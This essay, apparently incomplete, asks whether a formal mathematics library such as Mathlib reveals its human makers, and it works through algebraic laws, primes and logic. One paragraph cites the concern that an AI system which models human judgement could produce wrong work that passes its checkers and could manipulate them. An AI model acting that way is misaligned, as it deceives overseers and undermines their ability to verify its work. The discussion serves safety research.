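# What the choice of formalized mathematics reveals about the people who made it

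## Formal libraries and the choice of what goes into them

Formalized mathematics is mathematics written in a computer language so exact that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step of every proof. Lean, Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq all work in broadly the same way. A person types a statement and then a proof, and the program either accepts the steps or reports an error. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel makes the final check, testing the finished proof against a few logical axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how long it is. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains,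 no human could digest. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and vouched for the proof a day later.

Proving everything from the axioms each time would be hopeless, so users of a proof assistant build a formal library, a shared collection of definitions and theorems that the program has already checked and that new proofs can cite. The main one for Lean is Mathlib, which dates from 2017. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the library had 770 contributors and held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically by software. Twenty-eight maintainers decide which contributions to accept.

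Mathlib is no longer the largest body of Lean code. In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Mathlib. Claude's agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way and did most of the work of finding them, but people chose the final theorem, which Pierre de Fermat had stated in 1637.

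People also choose which problems go into a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which developers score AI systems. LeanEval, for instance, consists of theorems that mathematicians have already proved and that are short to state but hard to formalize in Lean.

### One theorem, line by line

Mathlib contains a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The page *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* on LeanSearch, a search site for the library, shows the full source. Its main lines are below.

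| Lean | What it means |
|---|---|
| `theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :` | Here is a theorem, with a name for later use, about any natural number n. |
| `∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p :=` | There exists a p that is at least n and is prime. The sign `:=` opens the proof. |
| `let p := minFac (n ! + 1)` | Multiply together the numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and call the smallest factor of the result (above 1) p. |
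| `have f1 : n ! + 1 ≠ 1` | The result is not 1, because the product n! is positive. |
| `have pp : Prime p` | So p is prime: the smallest factor of any number other than 1 always is. |
| `have np : n ≤ p` | And p is at least n. To see why, suppose that p were no bigger than n. |
| `have h₁ : p ∣ n !` | Then p would be one of the numbers in the product, and would divide n!. |
| `have h₂ : p ∣ 1` | It divides n! + 1 as well, so it would have to divide 1, which no prime does. |
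| `⟨p, np, pp⟩` | Hand over p, together with the two proofs about it. |

In the library, each `have` line also cites the earlier lemma that justifies it, such as `dvd_factorial` for the line `h₁`. A comment above the theorem credits it to Euclid, but the kernel ignores the comment.

### How many statements there are to choose from

The axioms determine whether a proof in a formal library is valid, but they don't explain why someone chose to formalize it. Infinitely many other theorems follow from the same axioms, and almost none of them are in any library.

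One project shows how lopsided the numbers are, because its members did write out everything in one small corner of algebra. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, took a set with a single operation ◇ that combines two elements into one, and considered every law that such an operation might obey. The commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, is an example, and so is the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Take the length of a law to be the number of times ◇ appears in it. The number of different laws then grows like this:

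| Uses of ◇ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 2 | 5 | 39 | 364 | 4,284 | 57,882 | 888,365 |

The growth has two sources. A law with n uses of ◇ has n + 2 places for letters. There are $C_{n+1}$ ways to arrange the brackets and the equals sign (C is a Catalan number) and $B_{n+2}$ ways to decide which places share a letter (B is a Bell number). Swapping the two sides gives the same law again, so for odd n the count is

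$$\frac{C_{n+1}\,B_{n+2}}{2}.$$

For n = 3 that is 14 × 52 / 2 = 364, and for n = 7 it is 15,120,105. Even n needs a small correction. There are already more than twice as many laws with six uses of ◇ as Mathlib has theorems and definitions combined, and each law is a one-line identity about one operation, with no numbers, sets or "if".

A law is true or false only of a particular operation, but the claim that every operation obeying law A also obeys law B is itself true or false. The project settled this claim in Lean for all 22,033,636 ordered pairs of the 4,694 laws with at most four uses of ◇. The implication holds in 8,178,279 cases. In each of the others, the theorem is that a counterexample exists. The project therefore settled about 77 times as many facts as Mathlib has theorems, in a part of algebra that takes a paragraph to describe.

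In the project's numbering, the commutative law is number 43 and the associative law is number 4512. Whole branches of algebra rest on those two, while most of the other laws on the list don't have names. Mathematics alone explains some of this neglect. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, which holds only when the set has no more than one element, so nobody could build much on them. Ignoring them is a forced choice, meaning one that any capable mathematicians would probably make because of the structure of mathematics. A contingent choice could have gone otherwise with different makers, a different history or different surroundings. The project's decision to stop at four uses of ◇ looks contingent. The prominence of the associative law is harder to classify, but there is a good case that it is forced, since doing one thing after another is always associative.

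### What remains when the names are gone

Mathlib contains many explicit traces of its makers, facts about them written into the text itself. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic checks that require a copyright header and a summary in every ordinary file. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) reproduces a file on the geometry of complex numbers that opens with the year 2021, a licence and the names of three people. The comment about Euclid is also an explicit trace, and a physical constant would be one too. Deleting the comments would not remove every trace, because some are in the working code. Mathlib's documentation for the file on primes shows an instruction that retires an old name as of July 9, 2026, a date in a human calendar.

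A selection trace is a fact about the makers that shows only in which statements they chose and in what order. To look for one, delete the header, the comments and the dates, and replace every name by an arbitrary label. The statement about primes becomes something like this:

```
theorem t4071 (a : d12) : ∃ b, d30 a b ∧ d288 b
```

The definitions of `d12`, `d30` and `d288` are still in the library under their blank labels, so a patient reader could work out that they are the natural numbers, "at most" and "prime". Euclid's name no longer appears. The reader could still infer from the theorem that the makers counted, noticed numbers that don't split into smaller factors, and wondered whether there are infinitely many of them. It is hard to imagine mathematicians who did not, so one can learn very little about the makers from the theorem alone.

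We can learn slightly more about the people who formalized the theorem from the surrounding code. Mathlib has three versions of the fact that there are infinitely many primes (a prime above every n, no upper bound on the primes, an infinite set of primes). Logically, one would be enough, so the repetition suggests that people wanted to use the fact in several settings. The proof also uses the factorial of n, whereas Euclid used a list of primes, though either approach would have worked.

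The links between theorems also remain when the names are gone. A dependency graph is the network that joins each theorem to the earlier results its proof uses. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted one with 308,129 entries and 8.4 million links from the February 2, 2026 version of the library. *TheoremGraph* (2026), which combines several later versions, has 351,397 entries and 9.3 million links. Counting the links to each result is an unreliable guide to the makers' interests, because Lean inserts 74.2% of the links automatically, without anything visible in the source. The second most cited entry, with 69,580 links, is the trivial fact that a thing equals itself, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a landmark of number theory, is not in the top hundred. Much of the raw graph therefore reflects the design of Lean, and anyone using it to study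 the mathematicians would first have to remove that part.

Li and colleagues also compared how people organize the library with how its parts depend on one another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match between folders and names is 0.71, but the match between names and the clusters in the dependency graph is only 0.34. The logical dependencies alone therefore only partly reproduce the familiar division into algebra, analysis and topology. Li and colleagues ask whether the pattern of dependencies is inherent in mathematics or a product of how people currently do it, but they leave the question open.

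### The alternate-universe test

In 2022 the AI safety researcher davidad (David Dalrymple) gave a criterion for data that carry no information about their makers. The data must have the same probability here as in "an alternate universe where AI was built by octopus minds". These octopuses are made of organosilicon, and their atoms follow the Bohr model, a 1913 description of the atom that is wrong in our universe. The data must therefore reveal nothing about the makers' physics or their psychology.

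As a formula: let D be the data and W some fact about the makers or their world, with possible values w, w′ and so on. Then D pass the test for W if

$$P(D \mid W = w) = P(D \mid W = w') \quad \text{for all } w, w'.$$

By Bayes' rule, seeing such data does not change a learner's beliefs about W, however clever the learner is.

Let W be the number of fingers the makers have, and suppose the learner initially considers eight and ten equally likely. It then receives the full table of implications between the 4,694 laws, along with the rule that generated it. Anyone who follows the rule gets the same table, so P(D | W) is 1 for both eight and ten fingers. The odds stay even and the data pass, but only because the learner takes the rule as given. If it can also treat the choice of rule as evidence, the probability of the table becomes P(rule | W), which may differ between makers. Bolan and colleagues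 took their goal from a question someone posted on a mathematics website in 2023.

A library with no names in it can still fail the test. Suppose it contains the school rule that 9 divides a number exactly when 9 divides the sum of its base-ten digits. This rule is true in every universe, as is the matching rule for 7 in base eight, and for b − 1 in any base b, but people tend to write down the rule for the base they use. Suppose ten-fingered makers would include the base-ten rule half the time and eight-fingered makers one time in a hundred. If the two were equally likely beforehand, finding the rule moves the odds to 50 to 1 in favour of ten fingers, or about 98%, even though the library never mentions hands. The same rule might well pass if W were the colour of the makers' sun, since whether data pass depends on which fact is being tested.

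A forced choice reveals almost nothing about the makers, since its probability is close to 1 whoever they are. A contingent choice may also reveal nothing. A proof that there are infinitely many primes can use a factorial instead of Euclid's list of primes, but that choice is informative only if the preference varies with some fact about the makers.

The question matters in AI safety because some researchers would like a very capable system that knows nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). A system with a good model of human judgement may produce work that looks right to the people checking it but is wrong, and the same model would make it better at manipulating them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses STEM AI, a proposal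 to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics so that it does not learn to model humans. A prover trained only on formal mathematics would be about the purest case. Claude, which helped to find the Riemann proof, is a general model and so is not an example. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, but they do not estimate how much.

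There are three main views of what a formal library reveals about the people who made it. One is that the selection reflects human minds and human history, so a library would reveal something about its makers even if it contained no names. Another is that mathematics itself determines most of the selection, so other capable mathematicians would have ended up with much the same theorems. The third, held by davidad, is that training data can pass the alternate-universe test if the people who prepare it are careful enough.

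## The view that the selection records human minds and history

In April 1937 Edward Huntington of Harvard gave a lecture to an Institute of Philosophy at Bowdoin College in Maine. The printed version, *The Method of Postulates* (1937), explains to non-mathematicians how a theory grows from a few starting assumptions, or postulates. Huntington also argued in the lecture that people decide what the theory is about.

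His example was Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". It starts with only two operations: ab can mean "a and b", and a′ can mean "not a". Huntington then added ∨ by definition:

$$a \vee b = (a'b')'$$

The right-hand side denies that a and b are both false, so ∨ means "or". One theorem is that a(b ∨ c) = ab ∨ ac. For example, tea with milk or lemon is either tea with milk or tea with lemon. The postulates determine what a(b ∨ c) equals, but, Huntington said, "there is nothing in the postulates which requires us to ask the question". They also give no reason for (a′b′)′ to have its own symbol when countless other combinations have none. People chose the postulates too. Huntington attributed all these choices to "human volition". The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh (2025), in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, quotes the passage and takes the argument much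 further.

Huntington showed that someone has to choose, but he didn't show that other makers would have chosen differently. Swapping true and false turns "and" into "or" (∨), and turns every theorem about one into a theorem about the other. Any makers who had "and" and "not" would have a good reason to notice this and to name "or". The view needs examples of choices that other makers would have been less likely to make.

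The choice of postulates is a better candidate. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an element that behaves like 1, and an inverse for every element. The rotations of a cube form one. In 1902 Huntington described groups with three axioms, and soon afterwards with four. E. H. Moore then used five, and in 1905 Leonard Dickson used a different four. Decades later William McCune used OTTER, a theorem-proving program, to prove that one axiom is enough:

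$$x \cdot (y \cdot (((z \cdot z^{-1}) \cdot (u \cdot y)^{-1}) \cdot x))^{-1} = u$$

It is easy to check that every group obeys this. The product z·z⁻¹ is 1, and (u·y)⁻¹ is y⁻¹·u⁻¹, so y cancels and the left-hand side simplifies to x·(u⁻¹·x)⁻¹, which is u. Proving the converse, that anything obeying the axiom is a group, took about thirty lines of machine proof that are very hard to follow. Venkatesh writes that he could never use this definition in his course.

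Textbooks and Mathlib use several short axioms instead. A learner could infer that the makers wanted definitions they could understand. That would be evidence that the makers did not reason like OTTER, but it would not show whether they were people or other creatures with limited memories.

### Where the axioms came from

Henri Poincaré made a related complaint a generation before Huntington. In 1899 David Hilbert published axioms for Euclidean geometry that were meant to let proofs proceed without any picture of space. He reportedly said that one should be able to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass". In *Poincaré’s review of Hilbert’s “Foundations of Geometry”* (1903), Poincaré imagined feeding the axioms into a logical machine. He appreciated Hilbert's achievement but objected that Hilbert had shown how everything follows from a first proposition without asking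 where people got it: "with its psychological origin, he does not concern himself."

According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the philosopher Colin McLarty reads Poincaré as wanting mechanical proof to check that people had stated their intuitions in full, not to replace intuition.

Replacing every name in a formal library with an arbitrary label does what Hilbert suggested with his beer glasses. Venkatesh argues that the original and relabelled versions are equivalent as mathematics but not as psychology, since nobody could learn geometry from the relabelled one. But the relabelled library would still contain the axioms, and somebody had a reason to pick them. For Euclidean geometry, the reason was presumably human experience of space. Poincaré's question about the origins of the axioms is a good one, but the answer need not be peculiar to people. Creatures with very different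 minds might have had much the same experience if they lived in the same space.

### Concepts that suit human thought

Venkatesh's own argument concerns concepts, the specialised terms in which mathematicians think, such as "group" or "smooth function". Concepts compress a large argument into pieces small enough for a human to remember, often by reusing something people already know. Notation can also reuse what is familiar. Carl Friedrich Gauss adapted the equals sign to make ≡, which marks a relation similar to equality. Huntington (1904), in *Sets of Independent Postulates for the Algebra of Logic*, drew circles around +, · and < so that readers would find the signs familiar but remember that they were undefined. Relabelling would remove all such signs but leave the concepts in place.

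One of Venkatesh's examples is the Hilbert space, a setting in which functions have lengths and angles like those of arrows in ordinary space. The usual distance between two functions f and g is

$$\|f-g\| = \sqrt{\int (f-g)^2}.$$

Suppose g is at most 1 away from both f and h. Then f and h are at most 2 apart, and if they are exactly 2 apart, g is halfway between them. This is obvious for three points on paper. It is also true of functions, where it is a fact about integrals that would take some work to prove from the definitions, but the concept of a Hilbert space lets a mathematician see it at once.

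Other ways of measuring the distance between functions match our sense of space less well. One is the area between the two graphs, ∫|f − g|, on the interval from 0 to 1. Let f be 0 everywhere and h be 2 everywhere, and let g be 2 on the left half and 0 on the right half. Then f and h are 2 apart and g is at distance 1 from each, but g is not halfway between them (the function equal to 1 everywhere is). So there was an alternative, and the popular choice is the one that matches our sense of space, as Venkatesh's view would predict. Another possible explanation is that squared distances also let us define right angles between functions, which the theory of Fourier series relies on, and makers with no sense of space could have wanted them for that.

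### The modulus ab + 1

His other main example compares a person with a machine. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, solved a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem was to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. The only answer is a = b = 1.

Venkatesh began, as number theorists often do, by working modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The prime divides both numbers exactly when

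$$a^n \equiv -b \quad\text{and}\quad b^n \equiv -a \pmod p.$$

If the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, these equations must hold for all large n or for none. After taking logarithms, he suspected that the trouble would come when p divides ab + 1. That case leads to a contradiction for every odd p, so ab + 1 must be a power of 2. An argument modulo 4 finishes the proof.

AlphaProof went straight to arithmetic modulo ab + 1, which is usually not prime. A proof along these lines is short. Let K = ab + 1. It has no factor in common with a or b, so by a theorem of Euler there is a number φ for which $a^\varphi$ and $b^\varphi$ both leave remainder 1. Now choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of φ. Then

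$$a(a^n + b) = a^{n+1} + ab \equiv 1 + ab \equiv 0 \pmod K,$$

so K divides aⁿ + b, and for the same reason it divides bⁿ + a. Since the greatest common divisor no longer changes, K must divide both numbers for every large n. But when n is a multiple of φ, aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1, and by symmetry b = 1 too. With a = 2 and b = 3, for instance, K is 7 and φ is 6. At n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7, and at n = 6 they are 67 and 731, neither of which is.

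A person might prefer primes because modulo a prime one can divide by anything except zero, so most of school algebra still works. This fails modulo 6, where 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 leave the same remainder, but cancelling the 2 would give the false result that 1 and 4 do too. Venkatesh finds composite moduli stressful, and he made this kind of mistake in his first attempt at the problem. Starting with primes also works on a wide range of problems, which saves him from remembering a separate trick for each. AlphaProof has different limits on time and memory, and there is no reason why primes should suit it. Venkatesh concludes that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out in mathematics because it is adapted to human psychology.

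Part of the reply is that primes are special whoever is counting, because they are exactly the moduli that allow division by everything except zero. The rest comes from other people's solutions to the same problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) gives three. Two work modulo ab + 1, as AlphaProof did, and the other takes a prime factor of ab + 1 and ends with an argument modulo 4, much like Venkatesh's. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2*, in Mathlib's archive, also uses ab + 1. IMOSLLean4's *IMO 2024 N4 (P2)*, another Lean proof, notes that every solution its author knows of considers that number.

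Nor is ab + 1 an inexplicable guess. Evan Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, explains how a person might think of it. Put n = −1, although the problem does not allow it, and the two numbers become

$$\frac1a + b = \frac{ab+1}{a}, \qquad \frac1b + a = \frac{ab+1}{b},$$

with ab + 1 in both numerators. Contestants could have met the same trick in a problem from the 2005 Olympiad. Chen adds that nobody seemed to know a solution that avoids both ab + 1 and its prime factors. What looked like a difference between a human and a machine is also a difference between one person and another, and the number itself seems to come from the problem.

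This doesn't prove that independent makers converge. Venkatesh compared himself with only one system, AlphaProof, on one problem, and AlphaProof had learned from people. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report training it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then practised on about 80 million formal problems, which another model had produced from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Its use of modular arithmetic is therefore unsurprising. Training also penalised each extra step in a proof, which might explain its preference for ab + 1, since dealing with all the prime factors at once is shorter.

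### Different aims and different tools

Venkatesh has better evidence from cases where groups of mathematicians did make different choices, as in linear algebra. Numerical analysts, who design calculations for computers, rely on the QR algorithm. They write a table of numbers A as a product QR, where Q preserves lengths and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Then they multiply the factors in the opposite order to get RQ, and repeat. For most tables, the numbers on the diagonal approach the eigenvalues, which measure how much A stretches space in certain directions. Pure mathematicians did not discover this, and very few of those Venkatesh asked knew it.

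Pure mathematicians know the first step of the QR algorithm as a theorem about replacing a set of directions with perpendicular ones. In that form, there is no obvious reason to multiply the two factors in reverse order and repeat the step. The two groups differ because pure mathematicians want definitions that work for every number system with division, while numerical analysts want methods for real numbers that keep rounding errors small. Both groups are human, so the difference does not come from the kind of mind they have. A library full of general theorems about linear maps, with no QR algorithm, would suggest that pure mathematicians had written it.

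Tools can leave a mark too. The modern theory of elliptic modular functions, a family of highly symmetrical functions important in number theory, uses one basic function called j. A century ago Heinrich Weber used three others, f, f₁ and f₂, which are redundant and have more complicated symmetries. But Weber calculated by hand. At √−11 the value of f is a root of

$$x^3 - 2x^2 + 2x - 2 = 0,$$

while the value of j is a root of

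$$x^3 - 1122662608x^2 + 270413882112x - 653249011576832 = 0.$$

With a computer the difference hardly matters. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, found another use for Weber's functions when he used the relations among them to solve a problem of Gauss's. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after his death, partly because it had some apparent gaps and Heegner was an outsider. Venkatesh suspects another reason was that Weber's style had gone out of fashion.

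These examples are the most convincing in the essay because alternatives existed and one can see why each group chose as it did. They suggest that a library could reveal its makers' aims and equipment more readily than it reveals human nature. But Venkatesh also gives examples of people working separately and reaching the same idea. Mathematicians and physicists independently discovered that certain groups of symmetries come in pairs, and no one connected the two discoveries until later. He leaves open whether such coincidences come from the unity of the world, a shared mathematical culture or the limits of our minds.

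### Forgotten and neglected mathematics

Euclid's *Elements*, from around 300 BC, shows how much tastes can change. Stephen Wolfram, in *The Empirical Metamathematics of Euclid and Beyond*, counts 465 theorems in its 13 books. Book 10, on irrational lengths, has 115 of them, almost a quarter of the total and more than twice as many as any other book. Many concern apotomes. An apotome is a difference x − y in which the ratio of x to y is irrational but the ratio of their squares is rational, such as √2 − 1. Euclid divided apotomes into six kinds. For the first kind, x and √(x² − y²) must both be rational, so 3 − √5 qualifies: x is 3, and √(9 − 5) is 2. One of his results, in modern notation, is that the square root of a first apotome is an apotome, as in

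$$\sqrt{3-\sqrt5} = \sqrt{\tfrac52} - \sqrt{\tfrac12}.$$

Hardly anyone studies apotomes today, and Euclid did not explain why he included them or anything else. A reader who found 115 theorems on the subject in a library could reasonably guess that its makers did geometry with lengths and had no algebraic notation. But mathematicians still have the numbers themselves. A student can check the equation above by squaring both sides, and √2 − 1 belongs to the general theory of algebraic numbers. Algebra made Euclid's classification unnecessary, so the example is stronger evidence that definitions and emphasis are contingent than that the underlying facts are.

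Other parts of the *Elements* remain central, including the infinity of the primes and Pythagoras's theorem. Their survival for more than two thousand years doesn't show that mathematics had to include them, because later mathematicians had all read Euclid or had teachers who had. Wolfram expects that some of the pattern in published theorems comes from historical accident and that some may reflect general features of mathematics.

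In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram makes a bolder claim, that people will come to see today's mathematics as "a small and surprisingly uncharacteristic sample of what is actually possible". The count of algebraic laws by Bolan and colleagues already shows that the sample is small. Wolfram calls it uncharacteristic because mathematicians look for places where shortcuts exist, so that one idea settles many cases. He thinks that theorems with no short route to a proof should lie close to existing mathematics in almost every direction, and that mathematicians have in effect defined their subject to avoid them.

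Even if Wolfram is right that human mathematics is an unusual sample of all theorems, other makers of mathematics who had to finish proofs with limited time and memory could arrive at a similar sample. They would also look for shortcuts, and they might find many of the same ones. His explanation therefore gives less support to the idea of a specifically human mathematics than his conclusion suggests.

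### A history with another axiom

In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, the set theorist Joel David Hamkins (2024) argues that even the axioms could have been different. There are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers, although both are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite size lies between these two sizes. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor refute it, and mathematicians do not usually assume it.

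Hamkins imagines a slightly different start to calculus. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz worked with infinitesimals, quantities that seemed to be infinitely small but not zero, and George Berkeley mocked the idea because nobody could explain what they were. In Hamkins's version, Newton and Leibniz are a little clearer. They explain that infinitesimals belong to a second, larger realm of numbers, now called the hyperreals, which fills every conceivable gap and obeys the same laws as the real numbers. Abraham Robinson proved in the 1960s that calculus can work this way, so they would have met no fundamental obstacle, and the hyperreals would have become as familiar as the real numbers.

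Around 1900, mathematicians were trying to describe each number system in a way that fit no other. Huntington supplied such a description for the real numbers in 1903. In the imaginary history, they would have wanted one for the hyperreals too. A natural candidate is the smallest system that obeys the algebraic laws of the real numbers and fills every gap that a countable list of numbers can mark out. Exactly one system fits this description if the continuum hypothesis is true, but several do if it is false. Mathematicians who had built calculus on the hyperreals would therefore have had a strong reason to make the hypothesis an axiom.

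Hamkins himself raises a serious difficulty, which is that the imaginary mathematicians could have adopted a description that needs no extra axiom. Jean Esterle found one in 1977. It replaces "smallest" with the condition that the system has a copy inside every other system of this kind. Hamkins answers that without the continuum hypothesis there would still be other natural candidates, and people would have to argue about which were the real hyperreals. He also concedes that his Newton and Leibniz need a more modern idea of number than people had at the time. In his support he can cite the logician Kurt Gödel, who predicted that later centuries would find it "a great oddity" that an exact theory of infinitesimals came 300 years after calculus.

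Hamkins claims that the continuum hypothesis could have been a basic axiom, not that it should be one. His is the most precise of the historical arguments, because he specifies what would have to change and proves the mathematical part of what would follow. A library that listed the hypothesis among its axioms would be some evidence that its makers had accepted infinitesimals early, but much weaker evidence about their minds. The mathematicians he imagines are still people, who make a few discoveries in a different order, and they arrive at the new axiom by insisting, as real mathematicians did, that a number system should have a description that fits only that system. Hamkins does not consider what makers without that standard would have done.

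## The view that mathematics itself forces most of the selection

While Hamkins imagined other people, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, imagined aliens. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that we could converse with aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think much as we do. Any problem solver, whatever it is made of, has limited time, space and materials, so it tries simple ideas before complicated ones. There are few simple ideas, so different searchers will find the same ones. Minsky called this the sparseness principle: if two simple processes produce similar things, the things are usually identical. He expected every intelligence to discover arithmetic in this way, though he warned that his arguments were "very weak".

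### A search through small machines

Part of his evidence was an experiment with Turing machines, which are computers reduced to a tape of symbols and a short list of rules. Each rule specifies what to write on the current square and which way to move next. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list every possible machine, starting with those that had the fewest rules, and see what each one did. The number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so they didn't get very far.

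Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. A machine needs only one rule to do this: on a blank square, write a 1 and move right. Minsky regarded these machines as counting. Machines that do something similar but not identical must turn up eventually, but they would be so much more complicated that he doubted any brain would think of one first.

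Minsky also argued that nobody can change arithmetic slightly. If we declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 has to be 0, and 4 + 5 has to be 3. Such systems have their uses, but not for counting objects. As a schoolboy, he had tried for days to invent numbers with a third sign besides plus and minus, but every multiplication table he wrote went wrong, as it had to. Suppose that there are exactly three signs, that multiplying signs gives a sign, and that we can always undo the multiplication. Then any sign multiplied together three times gives plus. But minus times minus is already plus, so three minuses give minus. Plus and minus are therefore the same, and 1 + 1 is 0. Four signs do work, as in the complex numbers, where they are 1, i, −1 and −i.

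An alien schoolchild would fail at three signs for the same reason, so this part of the argument is strong. The machine experiment is weaker, because a machine with only a tape can do almost nothing but lengthen a string, and other simple devices behave differently. Wolfram (2018), in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, recalls discovering in the early 1980s that cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to the colours of their neighbours, can produce very complex patterns from some of the simplest possible rules. A searcher who started with cellular automata might not find counting first.

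A library like Mathlib also goes far beyond counting. Minsky thought sparseness must eventually fail, since complicated things have many variations. Wolfram, in a note on the ordering of mathematical constructs, takes the idea a little further. In his experience, addition is the easiest operation to build in simple systems, followed by multiplication, powers, Fibonacci numbers, perfect numbers (such as 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3) and then primes. He suggests they may have appeared in history in roughly this order. This is only an impression, and Euclid's recipe for perfect numbers already requires a prime, which Wolfram's list puts later.

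### The theorems of logic, shortest first

Wolfram has much better evidence from logic, where textbooks provide an independent record of what people found interesting. In *A New Kind of Science* he listed the theorems of basic logic in order of increasing complexity and marked the 14 that typical textbooks name. Here they are in his order, in a usual form and in Huntington's notation, where ab is "a and b", a ∨ b is "a or b" and a′ is "not a".

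| Law | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | aa = a | a ∨ a = a |
| Commutativity | ab = ba | a ∨ b = b ∨ a |
| Double negation | (a′)′ = a | |
| Absorption | a(a ∨ b) = a | a ∨ ab = a |
| Noncontradiction, excluded middle | aa′ = bb′ | a ∨ a′ = b ∨ b′ |
| De Morgan's law | (ab)′ = a′ ∨ b′ | |
| Associativity | (ab)c = a(bc) | (a ∨ b) ∨ c = a ∨ (b ∨ c) |
| Distributivity | a(b ∨ c) = ab ∨ ac | a ∨ bc = (a ∨ b)(a ∨ c) |

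The two distributive laws are at positions 2,813 and 2,814. Textbooks leave exactly 2,800 of the theorems up to that point unnamed, so they are clearly not just naming the shortest ones.

Wolfram found a rule that almost reproduces their choice. A theorem gets a mark only if it doesn't follow from the theorems above it in the list. The theorem a(aa) = a gets no mark, because it follows from using idempotence (aa = a) twice. Commutativity does get one. It doesn't follow from idempotence, because if ab means "whichever of the two is written first", then aa is still a, but ab is a and ba is b.

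The rule marks 13 of the 14 named laws and no other theorem. It misses only the last law in the table, which follows from earlier ones:

$$(a\vee b)(a\vee c) = (a\vee b)a \vee (a\vee b)c = a \vee (ac \vee bc) = (a \vee ac)\vee bc = a \vee bc.$$

The first two steps use the other distributive law, and the rest use absorption, associativity and commutativity. Wolfram points out that this proof is much longer than the proofs of other theorems of similar size, and suggests that people may also care about theorems that are hard to derive. Another possible reason is symmetry. The law is the other distributive law with "and" and "or" exchanged, and five more of the laws in the table come in such pairs.

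The rule is probably the best evidence for the view that mathematics forces the selection, because it contains nothing about human history or teaching, yet picks out almost exactly the laws that generations of logicians chose to name. The likely explanation is that authors want a few laws from which everything else follows, as would any other makers who could not remember thousands of them.

The order of the list matters. Idempotence follows from the two absorption laws, since a = a(a ∨ a) and therefore a ∨ a = a ∨ a(a ∨ a) = a. The rule marks it only because it comes first. Any sensible measure of complexity would probably put aa = a before absorption, so this example does little harm. The choice of symbols is a more serious problem.

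### The same logic with one symbol

Logic doesn't need "and", "or" and "not". The single operation Nand is enough, where a ↑ b means that a and b are not both true. The usual operations become

$$a' = a\uparrow a, \qquad ab = (a\uparrow b)\uparrow(a\uparrow b), \qquad a\vee b = (a\uparrow a)\uparrow(b\uparrow b).$$

When the table is translated using only ↑, idempotence of "and", idempotence of "or" and double negation all become the same equation, (a ↑ a) ↑ (a ↑ a) = a. De Morgan's law follows from this equation too, because it reduces both sides of the law to a ↑ b. The two commutative laws both follow from a ↑ b = b ↑ a. Six laws that textbooks list separately have become two equations, so their number was partly a result of having three symbols.

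Wolfram applied his rule to a list of theorems about Nand. It marked six, the last at position 539. He thought the marked theorems agreed "rather well" with what a person might choose, but logicians have no tradition of naming theorems about Nand, so he had nothing to compare them with. A later text on the same site, Wolfram Science's *axiom systems of present day mathematics*, concedes that with Nand it is "less clear" which theorems are notable. The Nand experiment therefore doesn't really reproduce the agreement found in the first experiment.

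The nearest thing to a human choice for Nand is the set of axioms that various systems use, and these don't match the theorems the rule marks very well. In *Nand theorems*, Wolfram lists one system with axioms at positions 3, 15 and 568, and another with axioms at 4 and 855. The rule can't mark the theorems at 568 and 855, because the six it has already marked imply everything else.

Nand came late in the human history of logic. Aristotle catalogued valid arguments in the 4th century BC and George Boole turned logic into algebra in 1847, but nobody published the discovery that one logical operation can express all the others until the early 20th century. Modern processors, however, consist largely of Nand gates or the closely related Nor gates. Makers who started from circuits could have named other laws, although they would have agreed with us about which statements are true. Mathematics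 seems to largely determine which laws are worth naming, but only after someone has chosen the symbols.

### Where logic itself lies

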